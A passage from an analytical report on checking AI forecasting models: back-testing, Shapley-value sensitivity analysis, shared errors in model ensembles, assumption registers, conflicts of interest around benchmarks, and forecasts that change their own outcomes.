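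That result is a reason for modesty about elaborate models, but not a reason to use the simple rules to forecast catastrophes. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no disaster scores perfectly until one occurs.

The institute had hoped to use the near-term scores to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. A real relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. Still, nobody can currently cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters are either more or less worried about existential risk.

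In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that this can happen because two people may expect the same benchmark scores next year but disagree about how closely those scores relate to useful work. The actual scores then don't resolve their disagreement.

An error in a near-term forecast is evidence against a long-term forecast only to the extent that both depend on the same assumption. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmark results are a good reason to doubt their late dates for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe that depends mainly on people keeping control of the AI they build.

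The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to narrow the disagreement about risk. It brought together 22 people, one group giving a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds most. Suppose an event were ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If it happened, Bayes' rule would raise the 0.12% estimate to 1.2% and the 20% estimate to 71%. Even such unusually strong evidence would leave the two groups far apart.

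Forecasting skill may also fail to carry over to new kinds of questions. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 past predictions of when AI would arrive. The study found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". AI forecasting systems now raise the same problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that these systems match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance declines on other kinds.

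### Running a model on the past

A modeller who can't wait for the outcome can back-test the model by running it from an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and comparing the output with later events. Back-testing can expose bad models, as it did when titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards and found that it didn't match METR's earlier measurements.

Passing a back-test proves much less, because the modeller usually knows what happened and can adjust the model until it fits. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that forecasting bots, which are AI systems built to answer forecasting questions, had matched the best humans came from back-tests, and as of May live tests hadn't reliably reproduced them. In a back-test, a language model may already have seen the answer, or hints of it, in its training data. The bots have since caught up in live tests. Wilson (2026),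 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. The claims may have come true, but the back-tests were poor evidence for them when they were made.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that different sources give very different figures for the damage cyberattacks cause. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are useful because people can check them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers know they should review the model. This check works for a change that large, but if the sources disagree by a factor of three, nobody will be able to tell whether a predicted rise of 50% took place.

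Baselines for risk uplift will also get harder to measure as attackers use AI for more of their work, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Researchers may then have to recruit people and give AI to only some of them.

### Finding out which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis can be done before the outcome is known, but changing inputs one at a time can hide important effects of changing them together. In the medium-horizon calculation for biological anchors, assuming faster algorithmic progress and removing the limit on it moved the forecast date much further together than separately.

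Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide such a joint effect fairly between the inputs. The modeller makes the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

| Order of changes | Effect of the faster rate | Effect of removing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate first, then limit | 0 years | 16 years |
| Limit first, then rate | 12 years | 4 years |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 years | 10 years |

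Both inputs matter, but the limit matters more. The workshop participants suggested checking whether this ranking stays the same when the inputs come from other experts. Suppose another expert thinks the computing power required halves every year instead of every 7.6 months. The two changes together then move the date by about 11 years, and the Shapley values fall to about 3.5 years for the rate and 7.5 for the limit. The limit still ranks first, which suggests that a modeller with time to study only one input should start with the limit.

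A stable ranking shows that the model behaves consistently, but a wrong model can also be consistent. The ranking also covers only the factors included in the model. The first AI 2027 model left out the growing difficulty of research, so no analysis of its inputs could have shown how much that difficulty mattered.

### Testing one link

Researchers can sometimes test part of a model by experiment. Jackson and colleagues give the example of trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI system. These trials measure how much the system helps the novices, which is an input to models of cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with the model's estimate before adding them to the model, because otherwise the modellers lose the chance to learn how accurate their estimate was.

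METR's 2025 trial tested whether experienced software developers can tell how much AI speeds them up, as many forecasts assume people can. Sarma and colleagues report that developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The 19% figure was soon out of date, because METR's next trial found that AI made developers somewhat faster. However, developers may still misjudge the effect, which is a reason to distrust the staff surveys that recent forecasts depend on.

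Testing one step of a model improves the overall forecast only a little. Suppose a model multiplies four estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two, with independent errors. The product is typically wrong by a factor of four. If a perfect trial removed the error in one estimate, the product would still typically be wrong by a factor of 3.3. Trials are also easiest for technical steps. Nobody can run a trial to find out how many criminals will take up a new tool or how a government will respond to an attack.

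### When several models agree

Many workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Different questions require different models, and comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. They write that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions produce similar estimates.

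Comparing forecasts from different models can reveal a wrong assumption only if the models differ in that assumption. Suppose three teams forecast when AI will be able to automate some job. One studies benchmarks, another revenue and the third surveys of staff. They conclude that effective compute has to double 11, 12 and 13 more times, respectively. All three assume that it doubles every three months, so their forecasts are 33, 36 and 39 months from now. Then investment slows and each doubling takes six months. With that doubling time, the teams would have forecast 66, 72 and 78 months. Their original forecasts were within six months of each other, but each was about three years too early.

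Averaging can't remove an error that the models share. If each model has a typical error *d* of its own, and all have a typical error *s* in common, the average of *n* models is typically wrong by

√(*s*² + *d*²/*n*)

With *d* at 12 months, the result depends almost entirely on the shared error:

| Models averaged | Typical error with no shared error | Typical error with a shared error of 36 months |
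|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 38 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 37 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 36 months |

The forecasts would be about equally close together in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from their agreement which case applied. The AI Futures Project's three methods agreed in August 2026. All three then failed to predict the speed-up that the project inferred from METR's assessment in November, because they used the same account of AI-assisted research.

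Weather forecasters, who get new results every day, improve on a plain average of their models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. The same method would give Moss's four curves for METR's time horizon almost equal weight, because they fit past data about equally well. It also wouldn't produce an average date, because on one of the curves the longest horizons almost never arrive.

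A collection of models is more useful if modellers deliberately vary the assumption they are least sure of. In the example, a fourth team that let investment slow would have forecast a much later date and prompted a debate about investment, which would have been more useful than another forecast of three years. Models that give different estimates of the damage may still rank safeguards in the same order, but that agreement can also come from a shared mistake.

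### Keeping track of assumptions

An assumption may be reasonable when a modeller makes it and false a year later. Jackson and colleagues propose recording every assumption together with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, and watching for news that would overturn it. A register for some of the models in this report could include these entries:

| Assumption | Original grounds | What should prompt a review |
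|---|---|---|
| The computing power required halves every two to three years | Image-recognition networks | Measurements on language models |
| Staff can judge how much AI speeds them up | Surveys at AI companies | A trial in which belief and measurement differ |
| Defences stay fixed while attackers use AI | Attackers expected to adopt it first | Widespread use of AI by defenders |

Most participants thought modellers should revise a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, not only on fixed dates. An annual review would have left Cotra's January forecast unchanged until the year was over.

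The triggers for revising a forecast need precise wording. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering forecasts of slow progress when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. In March 2026, Cotra could already point to AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months. But those tasks came with unusually exact specifications and the results were imperfect, so a planner who wanted to keep the old forecast could say they didn't count.

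People also can't register an assumption they haven't noticed, such as the one in METR's code that flattened its success curves. Outsiders need to read the code to find such mistakes.

### Who makes the forecasts and who checks them

Few outsiders check AI forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues contrast AI forecasting with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups and public agencies have refined their models for decades. The best-known AI forecasting models usually come from a single team or person, and Sarma and colleagues write that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. Their account omits titotal's work on AI 2027, but titotal was a blogger working two months after publication, and no institution was responsible for checking the model sooner.

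The people involved also know one another and use one another's work. Cotra built the biological anchors model, came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, whose data the AI Futures Project uses. Epoch AI wrote its account of that survey with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. People who share friends, data and a way of thinking tend to make the same mistakes. These connections don't show bad faith, and the graders reported plenty of misses. Sarma and colleagues' review is also connected to its subject, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, while researchers directed them and checked the facts.

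AI companies have more direct interests, which can bias forecasts either way. Expectations of fast progress attract investors, while low estimates of risk help keep regulators away. The companies also influence the measurements. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking instead of the version it released. Neither case proves that a score was false, but forecasters had extended trends without knowing these facts.

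Companies can decide whether a forecast can be scored. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion to "high", but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. OpenAI also decided the outcome of a question about its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents gave a 30% chance that it would raise that rating to "high", and it did.

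Much of the best evidence about AI-assisted research is in companies' private records, such as productivity data and logs of changes to code. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing this evidence through a trusted consortium. Jackson and colleagues add that whoever audits a risk model shouldn't also sell services to its developer, and they suggest that evaluators could be assigned at random. They also point to NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, which began because companies were reluctant to give data directly to their regulator.

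An official body could combine many independent models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Jackson and colleagues warn that governments have pressed that panel for cautious estimates, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. An AI panel dominated by companies could have the same problem, while one dominated by people who joined because they feared AI could err in the other direction. Publishing the separate models beside the combined estimate would at least let readers see how the models differed.

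### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI can also affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The industry adopted it as a timetable, and companies invested to avoid falling behind. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a forecast of powerful AI by 2030 could make that date more likely by attracting money and talent, while a forecast of slow progress could make it less likely by discouraging investment and recruitment.

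Warnings that work tend to prevent the events they predict. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of a major AI-enabled attack next year, and a government responds with measures that cut it to 5%. If no attack happens, critics will say the model was alarmist, and its developers will say it prevented an attack. The outcome is little evidence for either view, because even if the model was right and nobody had acted, there was an 80% chance of no attack.

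Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what they assume people will do, as the AI Futures Project did in August 2026. Sarma and colleagues recommend also forecasting what would happen under different policies, which a government needs to know to choose between them. However, only one policy gets tried, so if a government slows AI down, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened otherwise.

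### Preparing without an accurate forecast

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model is meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty and doesn't have to predict the future perfectly. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with military planners' scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether such a war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready.

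This defence is sound for preparations that are worthwhile under most of the forecasts. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if an attack came. It is worth buying at any probability above 1%, so officials whose models give 5% and 50% can agree to buy it now. If the measure cost $200 million, it would be worth buying only above 20%, and the officials would have to find out which model is more accurate.

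Planners still need probabilities, because they can't afford to prepare for every plausible scenario. A model also does harm if it leaves out the scenario that happens, or if officials find its detail so convincing that they prepare for one date and neglect the rest. Sarma and colleagues advise putting more trust in trends in computing power and investment than in forecasts of a particular year, and they favour plans that officials can change quickly. Some of the forecasts they review put human-level AI one to four years away. If those are right, some of the checks in this section would come too late to help, and officials would have to act on models that nobody had properly tested.
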